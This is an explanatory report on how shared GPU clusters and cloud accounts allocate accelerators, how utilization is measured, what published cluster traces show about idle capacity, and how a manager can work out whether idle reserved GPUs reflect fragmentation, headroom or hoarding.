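# Quota hoarding and idle reservations in shared GPU clusters and cloud accounts

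## How shared clusters and cloud accounts hand out accelerators

Quota hoarding is keeping or requesting more shared computing capacity than a team currently needs, in case the team needs it later, while other teams wait for it. The capacity is mostly accelerators, which are chips that do many calculations in parallel. These are mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies and universities use to train and run machine-learning models. Some organisations own a cluster, a set of networked servers that software manages as one pool. Others rent servers from a cloud provider through an account, and many do both.

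Organisations share GPUs because they are expensive and each team's demand for them is uneven. A group may train a model for three weeks and then spend a month studying the results, while a customer service application is busy by day and quiet at night. If every team bought enough machines for its own peak, most would sit idle most of the time, so the organisation buys one pool and counts on the peaks falling at different times. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Alibaba cluster where 81 departments rent from a fleet of 155,410 GPUs and none may request more than its quota.

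A quota is the most capacity a team is entitled to request. The scheduler, the software that assigns GPUs to the people who request them, enforces quotas, among other things. Kubernetes (2022), an open-source project for running software across many servers, describes the task as deciding which jobs should wait, which can start immediately and what resources they can use.

### From a purchased GPU to useful work

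A GPU goes through several steps between purchase and useful work, and capacity can be lost at each. Once an organisation owns the GPUs, administrators divide them among teams by quota, which entitles a team to request a certain number but does not allocate any. When someone submits a job, the scheduler allocates specific GPUs to it, and nobody else can use them, whatever the job does. A GPU becomes active when the job runs calculations on it. It stays allocated but inactive while a job loads data or a session's user is away. Even an active GPU may do nothing useful, as when a training run with a wrong setting occupies eight GPUs for a week and produces a useless model.

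A team can keep capacity from others at two of these steps. It can hold allocated GPUs without running anything on them, which makes them unavailable to everyone else. It can also leave quota unused, and whether that hurts anyone depends on the scheduler's rules. Google Cloud's *Implement a Job queuing system with quota sharing between namespaces on GKE*, a tutorial for cluster administrators, starts with a case in which one team's jobs do not fill its quota while another team has several jobs pending. The second team can run jobs on the first team's unused share if the scheduler allows borrowing; otherwise, those GPUs sit idle.

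### One request through a cluster

Suppose an engineer on a team with a quota of 20 GPUs wants to use eight of them to adapt a language model to her company's documents. Her cluster runs Kubernetes with Kueue, an add-on that manages the job queue. She submits a short file that lists her program, the number of GPUs and her team's queue.

Verda, a company that rents out GPU clusters, tells its customers that Kueue keeps a job suspended and creates no pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs programs, until quota is available. On Verda's default setup, a job without the queue label bypasses Kueue entirely, so the quota limits only users who go through the queue, unless an administrator prevents the bypass.

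Jobs can wait and quota can sit unused even when nobody is hoarding GPUs. Under the rules in Kueue's *Cluster Queue*, a team's queue admits a job only if its requests, added to those of jobs already admitted, stay within the quota. If a team has a quota of 20 GPUs and its jobs already hold 14, an eight-GPU job has to wait. Waiting jobs are ordered by priority, then by age. If a four-GPU job is next in line, strict ordering makes it wait too, leaving six GPUs of the team's quota unused until the larger job can start. Under the default, best-effort ordering, the smaller job starts at once, and the larger one may have to wait longer.

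When enough of her colleagues' jobs finish, Kueue locks the quota for her eight GPUs. Kueue's *Concepts* calls this step "quota reservation", and the job starts once any further checks have also passed. In the rest of this report, a reservation is capacity set aside for one holder, whether or not anything runs on it. Other products use the word differently. In *Compute Governance for AI Teams*, Wolf and Erangey (2026) tell customers of ClearML, a vendor of AI infrastructure tools, that a reservation of four GPUs in its software keeps none of them back. It only moves the group's jobs to the front of the line when GPUs come free.

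After a job is admitted, the ordinary Kubernetes scheduler chooses a machine for it, according to Kueue's *Overview*. Quota is counted across the whole pool, but each server has a fixed number of GPUs and processors. The engineer may have quota for eight GPUs, and the cluster may have eight free, but if they are spread two each across four servers, a job that needs all eight in one server cannot start. Operators call this fragmentation. It also happens when a server has free GPUs but no free processors, or when the free GPUs are in the wrong part of the network.

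Once the pods start, the user holds the GPUs until the job ends. A training job ends by itself, but an interactive session, in which a developer writes and tests code, lasts until somebody closes it. Li and colleagues found that these development tasks ran longer than any other kind on Alibaba's cluster.

Slurm, the open-source scheduler common at universities and national laboratories, handles requests in much the same way but uses different terms. The engineer submits a script to a partition, a named group of servers, and charges it to an account with limits. Slurm can rank waiting jobs by several factors, including how long each has waited and how much the account has used lately. The rule that lowers a heavy recent user's priority is called fairshare. The job then keeps its GPUs until it exits or reaches its time limit, which users usually set themselves and have good reason to set too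 high.

### Why one job usually gets a whole GPU

An operating system can split a processor's time finely among many programs, but clusters hand out GPUs in larger units. According to Kubernetes' *Device Plugins*, users can request such devices only in whole numbers, the cluster cannot commit the same device twice, and containers (the packages in which programs run) cannot share one. *GPU allocation*, from the DRA Driver for NVIDIA GPUs documentation, describes a newer method that gives exclusive access to a full GPU by default and offers slices and sharing as options.

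Jobs rarely share a GPU on Alibaba's cluster, and the technical reasons are isolation and memory. Administrators can let several jobs take turns on one chip, but NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* warns that such jobs have no memory or fault isolation from each other, so one job's fault can crash another. Some GPUs can be partitioned in hardware, which does isolate jobs, but Li and colleagues judge this too coarse and inflexible for jobs whose load changes. They add that generative models fill so much of a GPU's memory that a second job often doesn't fit.

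A notebook that computes for five minutes a day therefore takes as much out of the pool as a job that computes day and night.

### Priority and preemption

Alibaba's cluster offers two priority levels. High-priority jobs cost more and keep their GPUs for as long as they run, while low-priority jobs cost less and may lose their GPUs at short notice. Nearly all jobs that answer live requests run at high priority, and nearly all batch jobs that process data with no user waiting run at low priority. Almost all developers' sessions also run at high priority, because a sudden stop would destroy unsaved work.

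Preemption means stopping a running job to give its GPUs to a job that has higher priority or belongs to the owner of the quota the first job is using. Kueue does not preempt jobs unless an administrator turns the feature on. When preemption is on, Kueue first selects jobs running on borrowed quota, then those with the lowest priority, then those that started most recently.

What the victim loses depends on its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its state from which it can resume. Li and colleagues define the preemption cost of a task as

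C = G × (t_now − t_checkpoint),

where G is the number of GPUs the task uses and the bracket is the time since the last checkpoint. A job on eight GPUs that last saved its state 90 minutes ago would lose 12 GPU-hours; had it saved ten minutes ago, it would lose about 1.3. Alibaba's scheduler stops the jobs whose loss is smallest. The handover itself is quick: a low-priority job gets a warning and at most 60 seconds to shut down, and the average eviction takes 13 seconds. That figure comes from one operator's own system, with software that users had prepared for eviction, and a team whose jobs do not save their state will count the cost differently.

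### One request through a cloud account

Suppose the engineer's company owns no cluster and rents servers through EC2, a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS). Her first obstacle is again a quota. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas*, every new account starts with default limits in each Region, a geographic area with its own data centres, and a request that would exceed a limit fails. The limit counts virtual processors, not GPUs. In an example on AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer site, two GPU servers with 96 virtual processors each use 192 of the allowance. She can request an increase. According to a forum answer on AWS re:Post that quotes AWS's documentation, AWS approves small increases automatically and sends larger ones to staff, who may ask what the servers are for.

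A request for a cloud GPU can fail even after the account's limit has been raised, because the provider may not have a machine available. AWS's *Troubleshoot Amazon EC2 instance launch issues* lists separate errors for the two cases. InstanceLimitExceeded means the account has reached its limit, and InsufficientInstanceCapacity means AWS does not have enough machines available at that moment. Google Cloud likewise defines its quotas as the maximum a customer can create "if those resources are available". A cloud quota therefore limits what an account can request without reserving any machines. Unused quota costs nothing and does not reduce what other customers can get, but teams that share an account also share its limit, so one team's running servers can use it up for the rest.

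When AWS doesn't have enough servers available to fill a request, it advises customers to wait a few minutes, try another type of server, or split the request, for instance into three requests for five servers instead of one for 15. Splitting helps a job that can start with some of its servers. If a job needs all 15 at once and only one request succeeds, the customer pays for five idle servers and has a reason to keep them, since they may be hard to get again.

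To be sure of having machines, she needs a capacity reservation, which AWS charges for at the ordinary hourly rate whether she uses it or not. In an example from AWS's *Capacity Reservation pricing and billing*, a customer who reserves 20 servers and runs 15 is billed for 15 running servers and five unused ones. Billing starts when AWS sets the capacity aside and stops when the customer cancels. Customers can cancel an immediate reservation at any time, but a reservation for a future date has a commitment period and may carry a cancellation charge. For GPU work, AWS also sells Capacity Blocks, which customers book ahead for fixed dates. According to AWS's *Capacity Blocks pricing and billing*, the full price is due at booking.

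Spending commitments look similar to capacity reservations on an invoice, but they generally provide a discount rather than capacity. According to AWS, a customer with a Savings Plan commits to spending a certain number of dollars per hour in return for lower prices. AWS's *Savings Plans* lists a maximum discount of 72% and notes that the plan reserves no capacity, though a customer can combine it with a reservation. A Reserved Instance is also a billing discount, despite its name. The customer commits for one or three years and, according to AWS re:Post, pays whether or not a matching server ran. However, AWS's comparison of the products notes that a Reserved Instance tied to a single zone (one group of data centres within a Region) also reserves capacity there.

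| Instrument | What the customer gets | Holds machines? | Charge while nothing runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service quota | Permission to request up to a limit | No | None |
| Capacity reservation | Servers of one type in one zone | Yes | Full hourly rate |
| Capacity Block | GPU servers for booked dates | Yes | Whole price, in advance |
| Savings Plan | Lower prices for a promised hourly spend | No | The promised spend |
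| Reserved Instance, regional | Lower price for one or three years | No | The agreed price |
| Reserved Instance, zonal | The same, plus capacity in one zone | Yes | The agreed price |

### Three ratios

People quote at least three numbers as a cluster's "utilization". The allocation ratio is the share of the cluster's GPUs that the scheduler has assigned to jobs at a given time. The active share is the share of those allocated GPUs that run any calculation over a stated period. SM utilization is the reading that monitoring tools give for how busy the streaming multiprocessors are, which are the units of an Nvidia chip that do the calculating.

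In a hypothetical cluster of 1,000 GPUs, jobs hold 900, and 630 of those are active, with an average SM utilization of 40% across the active GPUs. The allocation ratio is 90% and the active share is 70%, so the cluster uses about 25% of its compute capacity (90% × 70% × 40%). A manager who hears only the 90% figure will want to buy more GPUs instead of finding out who is wasting the existing ones. The denominator for SM utilization also needs checking, because many dashboards average over all allocated GPUs, including idle ones, which would lower the 40% in this example to 28%.

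Tools also differ in what they count as streaming multiprocessor (SM) utilization. Nvidia's everyday command-line tool reports the share of time in which at least one program was running on the chip, so a tiny program that never stops can produce a reading of 100%. Nvidia's detailed profiler, Nsight Compute, reports the throughput of the multiprocessors' pipelines as a percentage of their sustained peak, but even that stricter measure can mislead. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) reports a language model whose matrix calculations showed about 72% utilization, although only half of each block of rows that the chip processed held real data. The counter registers hardware activity even when the chip is processing padding or computing results nobody needs.

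### Idle capacity, headroom, hoarding and gaming

Idle capacity means GPUs observed doing no work during a stated period. The term doesn't imply that anyone is at fault, since the GPUs may be free but too fragmented for jobs to use, or a job may be holding them while it waits for data.

Defensive headroom is spare capacity that a team holds on purpose for traffic peaks, the failure of another site or a planned event, and it looks idle on nearly every day of the year even when it works as intended. Alibaba's users gave Li and colleagues the same three reasons for requesting more than they used. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Pricing* recommends capacity reservations for critical events, high availability and disaster recovery.

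A team hoards capacity when it holds or requests more than it currently needs, so as not to be without it later, while others are waiting. Leaving GPUs idle is not hoarding unless these conditions are met. Gaming a sharing rule means following its letter while defeating its purpose, for instance by running a meaningless program so that a monitor does not flag a GPU as idle. A team can hoard without gaming any rule by leaving a large reservation in place, and it can game a priority rule to get GPUs that it uses fully.

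Two teams might each leave 64 GPUs idle while other jobs queue. One runs a payment service, has measured its holiday peak at 60 GPUs, and would need them within minutes if its other site failed. The other finished a project in the spring and has kept the allocation because getting it took four months. In both cases, the monitoring data show that the GPUs are idle, and the scheduler's queue shows that someone else wants them. These data can't show whether a team needs the capacity or why it is keeping it. To judge that, someone has to compare the request with past peaks, ask what the capacity is for, and decide whether the answer is good enough.

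## How much capacity sits idle in the published cluster traces

A cluster trace is a log of the jobs that ran on a cluster over some weeks or months, usually with readings of how busy the GPUs were. Researchers and operators publish traces mainly so that others can test schedulers on real workloads. Traces are also the best public evidence on idle GPUs, because few organisations let outsiders look inside their clusters.

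Every trace shows substantial idle capacity, but the headline utilization figures range from 6% to 68%. Most of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted, so a figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the study was designed.

### Alibaba's cluster in 2025

Li and colleagues logged six months of 2025 on Alibaba Serverless Infrastructure (ASI), a 155,410-GPU cluster. Their trace covers about 14 million jobs, and monitoring software sampled each running task every 20 seconds. Online inference (answering live requests) makes up 54.6% of the workload, offline inference (batch jobs) 21.6%, training 19.5% and developers' interactive sessions 3.4%.

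High-priority jobs were allocated 68% of the GPUs on average, which left nearly a third of the fleet, or roughly 50,000 GPUs, without a job that had a guaranteed claim on them. Low-priority jobs filled most of that gap and raised the allocation ratio to 93%.

High-priority jobs held 87% of the Nvidia A10s, an older chip that runs established services, but only 43% of a chip from another vendor that the paper calls XPU-A. Users were slow to adopt XPU-A because it first ran generative models at 80% of the performance of Nvidia's comparable H20, so these GPUs could sit idle without anyone hoarding them. Because XPU-A makes up a fifth of the fleet, it accounts for about a third of the capacity not held by high-priority jobs.

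Measured GPU use was far lower than the allocation ratio. Online-inference jobs had a median SM utilization of 6% and used a median of 30% of their GPU memory. Li and colleagues collected these readings from the GPU drivers and give NVML, the library behind Nvidia's nvidia-smi command-line tool, as an example source. If the 6% is the looser utilization measure that NVML reports, the jobs used even less of the chips' compute capacity.

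A reading of 6% doesn't mean that the GPU could be reassigned. Generative models in live service used 5% of the compute capacity but 94% of the memory, because the model has to stay loaded to answer the next request. Older kinds of model, such as those that recommend products, used 6% of the compute capacity and 20% of the memory, leaving most of both free. Alibaba's Qwen language models, among the most popular in live service, had a median SM utilization of 26%, about five times the figure for generative models as a group. The paper doesn't explain the difference, though popular models may get more traffic.

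Li and colleagues found that developers' sessions had the lowest utilization of processors, main memory, GPU compute and GPU memory. These sessions also requested the most processors per GPU, a median of 16, compared with 11 for training and eight for online inference. An administrator looking for idle GPUs will therefore find developers' sessions first. It is less clear whether closing them would free much capacity. They make up a small share of jobs but run longer than any other kind of task, so their share of GPU time may be larger.

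The median scheduling delay on ASI was one second, and 90% of high-priority tasks started within 101 seconds. The largest trace therefore shows idle GPUs without the queue that would point to hoarding. The short delays don't prove that every department had enough GPUs, because demand beyond a department's quota never shows up as a waiting job.

Some jobs hold GPUs without ever starting properly. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Zhang and Liao, 2026) reanalysed the released ASI trace and found that 52.70% of 40.1 million execution records never became ready to run. This figure counts every record equally, however long it lasted, so it can't be converted into a share of GPU time.

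### Idle GPUs beside long queues at universities

At Princeton University, some users queued for days for a cluster whose GPUs averaged 29% compute utilization. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, October 2026) reports ten days of measurements from autumn 2024, covering 319 Nvidia A100 GPUs in 89 servers and 7,399 jobs submitted by 150 people. The median single-GPU job waited nearly two hours, and the median multi-GPU job waited two days, though the two-day figure comes from a small sample of 343 jobs.

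Sheinberg and colleagues measured compute use more strictly than most. They took readings ten times a second from DCGM, Nvidia's monitoring software for data centres, which accounts for how many of a chip's multiprocessors are busy. The command-line tool would have given a figure higher than 29% for the same ten days.

Most of the unused capacity behind the cluster's 29% was in jobs that ran but used their GPUs lightly. Half of all jobs averaged less than 5% SM utilization, and over 70% used less than a fifth of their GPU's memory. Jobs that never used their GPUs took up only 2.82% of the reserved GPU time, and most of that (2.15%) went to jobs that lasted more than eight hours.

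The 2.82% is a low estimate of what a manager would call idle reservations, because it includes only jobs that were idle from start to finish. It excludes a session that computes for one minute and then sits untouched for two days.

Users' inaccurate time estimates may have made the queue worse. Only about 20% of jobs had runtimes within a factor of two of the time requested, and a third ran into their time limit. Sheinberg and colleagues argue that such estimates lead to poor scheduling decisions and lengthen everyone's wait. This is plausible, but they did not test it by running the same jobs with accurate estimates.

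Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found even lower use in *DeepShare*, which studied another university's cluster that divides its 219 GPUs among 12 groups by fixed monthly quotas. Over one week, compute utilization averaged 19.8% and memory utilization 18.5%. Short jobs made up 62% of submissions, and their median wait was 47 minutes, compared with a median run time of half an hour or less.

The weekly pattern of job submissions suggests how quotas contributed to idle capacity. People submitted most of their jobs between 10:00 and 12:00 and between 14:00 and 18:00. These bursts used up a group's quota, and its allocation then sat idle until the group's next busy period. Other groups could not use the idle GPUs, so their jobs queued while GPUs were free.

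Wang and colleagues give no date for the week, and a conference deadline or holiday could easily have made it unusual. They also collected the data to argue for a new scheduler that lends out unused quota. That doesn't make the measurements wrong, but it is a reason to look for the same pattern elsewhere before blaming quotas in general.

The most recent measurements come from a third university, where Lei, Fernandez and colleagues recorded the activity of 756 GPUs every second from 4 February to 7 March 2026 for *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026). To measure how much electricity idle GPUs waste, they sorted the time that jobs held GPUs into three states. In jobs that lasted at least two hours, the GPU was active 61% of the time. It had a program loaded but was doing almost nothing 15% of the time, and it had no program loaded the other 24%.

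For someone looking for capacity to recover, the 24% with no program loaded matters more than the 15% with a program loaded but idle. Lei and colleagues ignored pauses shorter than five seconds, yet half of the pauses they counted with a program loaded lasted nine seconds or less, too short for any scheduler to give the GPU to another job. One in a hundred lasted 14 minutes or more. Time with no program loaded is closer to what people mean by an idle reservation, though some of it has an ordinary explanation, such as a job downloading a large model before it starts computing.

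Lei and colleagues' figure for GPUs that jobs held without using is 24%, more than eight times Sheinberg and colleagues' 2.82%. The gap comes at least partly from different counting rules. Lei and colleagues added up every idle period, including those inside jobs that later used their GPUs, and left out jobs shorter than two hours.

### Earlier traces, 2017 to 2023

The first widely used trace of this kind came from Microsoft's Philly cluster. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019) covers 75 days at the end of 2017 and 96,260 jobs from 14 groups on thousands of GPUs. The GPUs in use averaged 52% utilization. Jeon and colleagues call this an upper bound because their monitoring could only detect whether any of a chip's multiprocessors was working. Utilization was lower for jobs spread over more servers, with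 16-GPU jobs averaging 44% on two servers and 29% on eight.

Philly also shows why jobs can queue while GPUs are free. Jeon and colleagues separated delays caused by a group using up its quota from delays caused by fragmentation, where the scheduler could not find enough free GPUs close together. Fragmentation caused about 80% of the total waiting time and 97.9% of the delays among jobs that needed more than eight GPUs. When a third of the GPUs were free, fewer than 4.5% of the servers were completely empty. Philly lent unused quota to other groups and could take it back by preemption, so running out of quota was a smaller obstacle there than on the cluster that Wang and colleagues studied.

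SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, ran its Helios clusters on stricter rules. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2021) report in *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* that each server belonged to one group, groups could not exceed their quotas, and the scheduler never preempted a job. The trace covers 6,416 GPUs in four clusters from April to September 2020, with 3.36 million jobs, over half of which used no GPU. Demand was regular enough that Hu and colleagues designed a service to predict it and switch off unneeded servers. They estimate it would raise the share of powered-on servers in use by up to 13%.

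Alibaba's earlier trace, which Weng and colleagues described in 2022, covers 6,742 GPUs on its machine-learning platform, PAI, over two months of 2020. *Harvest* (Gopal and Kaffes, 2026) found that machines were using at most a fifth of their GPU memory in about 68% of 959,080 snapshots from the trace. Wang and colleagues cite an average utilization of 25% to 50% for the same platform.

Acme, a data centre where Shanghai AI Laboratory develops language models, looked different. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (Hu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) covers six months of 2023, with 1.09 million jobs on 4,704 A100 GPUs. Gopal and Kaffes, citing that study, report that half of the GPUs in Kalos, one of Acme's clusters, used more than 75% of their memory. Jobs were also unusually short, with a median of two minutes according to Li and colleagues, because 93% of them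 were quick tests of models.

### What has changed since 2020

The clearest change at Alibaba is that jobs have almost stopped sharing GPUs. On PAI, 81% of tasks requested a fraction of a GPU, and those tasks accounted for 45% of the GPUs requested. In Li and colleagues' chart for ASI, those shares are 15% and 2%. Most of the idle capacity on ASI consists of whole GPUs. Leftover fractions of a GPU, which researchers who worked with the PAI trace often treated as the main waste to recover, are negligible there.

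Jobs have also grown. The mean request rose from 2.6 GPUs on PAI to 11 on ASI, and the median run time from 23 minutes to five hours. Over 99% of ASI's jobs require a particular GPU model, compared with 6% in the earlier study. Those jobs can't use a free GPU of another model, so a fleet with many kinds of GPU can have idle GPUs and unmet demand at the same time.

Some of this contrast may reflect who used each platform. PAI's trace covers only older kinds of neural networks, while ASI mixes those with generative models and serves departments that run live services. The two traces can't show how much any one group of users changed its habits.

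### The figures side by side

The studies measure five different things: the allocation ratio, the active share, compute utilization, memory use, and the share of GPU time that went to failed jobs.

| Cluster and source | Period | GPUs | What the number measures | Counted over | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba ASI (Li and colleagues) | 6 months, 2025 | 155,410 | Allocation ratio, high-priority jobs only | All GPUs | 68% |
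| Alibaba ASI (Li and colleagues) | Same | Same | SM utilization, median | Online-inference jobs | 6% |
| University (Lei and colleagues) | 31 days, Feb–Mar 2026 | 756 | Active share | GPU time held by jobs of 2 hours or more | 61% |
| Princeton (Sheinberg and colleagues) | 10 days, autumn 2024 | 319 | SM utilization (strict), mean | Whole cluster | 29% |
| University with monthly quotas (Wang and colleagues) | 1 week, undated | 219 | Compute utilization, mean | Whole cluster | 19.8% |
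| Acme, Kalos cluster (Gopal and Kaffes) | 6 months, 2023 | 4,704 in all of Acme | Memory use | GPUs | Half use over 75% |
| Alibaba PAI (Gopal and Kaffes) | 2 months, 2020 | 6,742 | Memory use | Machines | 68% use 20% or less |
| SenseTime Helios (Hu and colleagues) | 6 months, 2020 | 6,416 | Share of GPU time that went to failed jobs | GPU time of all jobs | 9.3% |
| Microsoft Philly (Jeon and colleagues) | 75 days, 2017 | Thousands | SM utilization (loose), mean | GPUs in use | 52% |

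### Why nobody should average them

People often say that GPU utilization in industry is 25% to 50%. Zhang and Liao cite a review that reports this range for Alibaba, SenseTime and Microsoft, and Wang and colleagues write that production clusters run at 25% to 52% overall. The 52% figure matches the Philly result, which Jeon and colleagues calculated only for GPUs assigned to jobs. Utilization across the whole Philly cluster must have been lower, because some GPUs were free.

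Two studies can also classify the same GPU in opposite ways. Suppose a GPU serves a language model at a steady 6% SM utilization. Lei and colleagues count a GPU as active whenever any of their activity signals is above 5%, so they would count this one as active 100% of the time. The method Li and colleagues used would give 6%. Both numbers are correct, but averaging them would be meaningless.

Whether a study counts jobs or GPU time matters just as much. At Princeton, half the jobs averaged less than 5% SM utilization, yet the cluster averaged 29%. A median across jobs gives short jobs the same weight as long ones, although the 14.1% of jobs that lasted under a minute and never used their GPUs took only 0.02% of the reserved GPU time. Job medians, including ASI's 6%, can therefore be far from the average for the hardware.

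The labels are also unreliable. Hu and colleagues define cluster utilization as the share of GPUs that are active, but the Helios trace consists of the scheduler's job logs and daily quota settings. "Active" probably means that a job held the GPU, which would make the measure an allocation ratio. Sheinberg and colleagues, however, describe Helios as a study that sampled the GPUs' own readings every 100 seconds. For the Philly cluster, Jeon and colleagues attribute 17.8% of GPU time to jobs that failed and 37.7% to jobs that users stopped, while Hu and colleagues, using the same cluster's logs, attribute over a third to failed jobs. The two teams probably sorted stopped and failed jobs differently.

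The type of work affects how long a GPU sits idle, even when the model and hardware stay the same. Lei and colleagues ran one language model on one type of GPU and fed it requests based on public logs from several companies' services. The GPU was inactive 14% of the time with the request pattern from Alibaba's Qwen chat service, but 76% of the time with the pattern from a coding service on Microsoft's Azure, whose requests kept it busy only briefly. An organisation that mostly serves live requests should expect lower GPU utilisation than one that mostly trains models.

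University clusters have different users and workloads from company clusters. At Princeton, two chemistry departments reserved 61% of the GPU time and computer science less than 5%. Lei and colleagues warn that academic clusters have more debugging, short jobs and interactive sessions than many production clusters, and they don't present their overall utilization as representative of industry. The university studies are good evidence that long queues and idle GPUs can coexist, but weak evidence of how much capacity a company would find idle.

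The published traces mostly leave out the clusters that train the largest models. Li and colleagues excluded the pre-training of very large models from their trace because it usually runs on dedicated clusters with the newest hardware. Acme comes closest to covering such clusters, but its data are from 2023 and from fewer than 5,000 GPUs. Li and colleagues mention other published work on training runs with tens of thousands of GPUs, but that work is about stability. The traces therefore cannot show how much capacity sits idle at the companies that spend the most on GPUs. A training run that fills a cluster for months might leave very little idle, or it might leave a lot while engineers repair faults and prepare the next run.

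Finally, most of these researchers set out to build or argue for a better scheduler, and a wasteful cluster makes a stronger case for one. An operator whose GPUs are 90% busy has less reason to publish. It is hard to say how much this skews the published figures, since operators who publish nothing may have more or less idle capacity than those who do.

### What a trace cannot show

Monitoring data can't reveal why a team keeps idle GPUs, and the details that a published trace adds don't help much. Zhang and Liao list the nine attributes that they could observe for each request in the ASI trace:

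- the model of GPU and the number requested
- the type of job, the type of AI model and whether the model was generative
- the priority and the declared duration
- the scheduling delay
- the number of other requests on the same machine

None of these records a user's reason for keeping a GPU.

Researchers have to guess why GPUs in a trace sat idle. Sheinberg and colleagues suggest two explanations for the jobs that held GPUs for more than eight hours without using them: users requested a GPU by accident, or they reserved one optimistically and then didn't need it. A third possibility is that some users kept the GPU because they expected to queue for days to get another. All three would produce identical readings. Lei and colleagues couldn't see their users' code either, so they inferred the likely causes of short pauses from machine activity in the seconds beforehand. That method can identify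 a program waiting for data from a disk, but not what a user was planning.

A trace also leaves out demand that never became a job. People who expect a two-day wait may ask for one GPU instead of four, or not ask at all. Sheinberg and colleagues suspect that long waits led users to request fewer GPUs at Princeton, where 95% of jobs requested only one. If they are right, the queue understates demand for the idle capacity, and a manager who relies on it would conclude that hoarding didn't matter because too few people were waiting.

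Li and colleagues talked to Alibaba's users to learn why they keep spare capacity, but people who hoard GPUs have good reason to give the same answers.

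## Working out why reserved GPUs are idle

It is easier to judge an owner's reasons for holding idle GPUs after ruling out causes that have nothing to do with the owner. A GPU may be idle because its server has no free CPU cores, because the job that holds it crashed while starting, or because a service keeps it ready for the evening peak. Utilization is low nearly everywhere, so a manager who starts by looking for hoarders may take it as proof of hoarding.

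It is safer to work in a fixed order, starting with a time window and a definition of idle. The next step is to separate the GPUs that no job holds from those that a job holds, then assign causes within each group. Only GPUs whose idleness remains unexplained directly raise the question of hoarding.

This section uses a hypothetical cluster of 1,000 GPUs as an example. Over one week, jobs hold an average of 850 GPUs, of which 600 are active. The active GPUs have a mean SM utilization of 50%. Other jobs are waiting for GPUs all week. The cluster uses 30% of its compute capacity (600 × 50% ÷ 1,000), and its manager wants to know why the other 70%, equivalent to 700 GPUs, goes unused.

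### Choosing the window and the definition of idle

The measurement window should cover at least a full week, because demand varies with the time of day and the day of the week. On Alibaba's ASI cluster, Li and colleagues found that training and live services requested far more GPUs by day than late at night, and that the utilization of offline batch jobs dropped sharply at the weekend.

Fleet size can also change within the window. Zhang and Liao report that ASI grew from 111,321 to 155,410 GPUs during its six-month trace. Dividing the GPUs allocated to the first month's jobs by the final number of GPUs would understate the allocation rate by more than a quarter.

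A manager should check early that the job records add up to the allocation the scheduler reports. On ASI, Zhang and Liao found from the job records that jobs requested 43.4% of the GPU-hours the cluster supplied, whereas Li and colleagues give an average allocation ratio of 93%. Zhang and Liao don't reconcile the two figures. Missing or truncated job records would produce such a gap, and a difference in what each team counted might too. A manager who finds a similar gap should resolve the discrepancy before blaming anybody, because GPUs whose job records are missing will look unused.

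A definition of idle needs an activity level and a minimum duration. Lei and colleagues count a GPU with a program loaded as idle when, for at least five seconds, all its compute and memory signals are below 5% and its communication traffic is below 1 GB per second. Requiring every signal to be low avoids counting a GPU as idle when its multiprocessors are inactive but it is receiving data from another chip.

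The choice of monitoring tool matters less for finding completely idle GPUs than for measuring how heavily the others are used. Nvidia's command-line tool can make a nearly idle GPU look busy, but a reading of zero still means that no program was computing.

The minimum duration should depend on what the manager could do with the GPU. Lei and colleagues chose five seconds because they were studying electricity. A manager who wants to give the GPU to someone else needs a gap long enough for another job to start and finish. Half of the ASI job records that Zhang and Liao analysed had a declared duration of 25 minutes or less, so an idle hour would have been long enough for many such jobs. The example cluster uses one hour.

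### Free GPUs that waiting jobs cannot use

In the example, 150 GPUs have no job on them. GPU monitoring doesn't show why, so the manager needs the scheduler's log and a record of the free GPUs and processors on each server. For each waiting job, the manager checks whether its team had quota left and whether any server had enough free capacity to run it. If the team had quota but no server had room, the cause is fragmentation. If a server had room but the team had reached its quota while other teams' quotas went unused, the cause is unused quota. A job that fails both checks counts as fragmentation, because a larger quota would not have started it. If no jobs are waiting, the free GPUs are surplus.

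Say that these checks assign 90 of the 150 GPUs to fragmentation and 60 to unused quota.

Li and colleagues measured fragmentation on ASI by asking how many idle GPUs a request of a given size could not use:

| Request | Idle GPUs the request could not use | Share of all idle GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GPU, 8 processors | about 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 GPU, 12 processors | about 2,000 | 6% |
| 4 GPUs, 32 processors | about 3,000 | 11% |
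| 4 GPUs, 48 processors | about 4,000 | 14% |
| 4 GPUs, 64 processors | about 5,000 | 16% |
| 8 GPUs, 64 processors | about 5,000 | 17% |
| 8 GPUs, 96 processors | about 7,000 | 22% |
| 8 GPUs, 128 processors | about 9,000 | 28% |

Two problems explain nearly all of these cases. For requests from four GPUs with 32 processors up to eight GPUs with 64, the main problem was stranded GPUs, which are those left over on partly filled servers. For the request with 128 processors and for single-GPU requests, the main problem was that servers with free GPUs had run out of processors. A single-GPU request could use any free GPU, so only processors could be missing.

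Alibaba also runs CPU-only jobs on its GPU servers to use spare CPU cores. On 80% of the servers, these jobs use more CPU cores than the GPU jobs do. That may add to the shortage, though Li and colleagues discuss it only as a cause of slower training.

Fragmentation can explain only some of the idle GPUs in the table. Even the most demanding request could have used 72% of them, so those GPUs must have been idle for another reason, such as a quota or a lack of demand. A manager should run the check with the requests that are actually in the queue, because a cluster that is badly fragmented for eight-GPU jobs may have plenty of room for single-GPU ones.

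Network limits matter for the largest jobs. When a model is spread over many servers, its GPUs exchange data constantly, and Li and colleagues measured 27% more bandwidth when all the GPUs were on the same network switch than when they were spread across several. Users therefore often require a single switch. Li and colleagues counted how many 128-GPU jobs ASI's free capacity could hold with and without that requirement. The requirement cut the number from eight to zero for Nvidia's A100 and from 32 to 17 for the H20, but only from 87 to 77 for XPU-A, the less popular chip from another vendor. For 256-GPU jobs, the H20 number fell from 15 to four. The GPUs that the requirement rules out are free capacity, not GPUs held by the users who set it.

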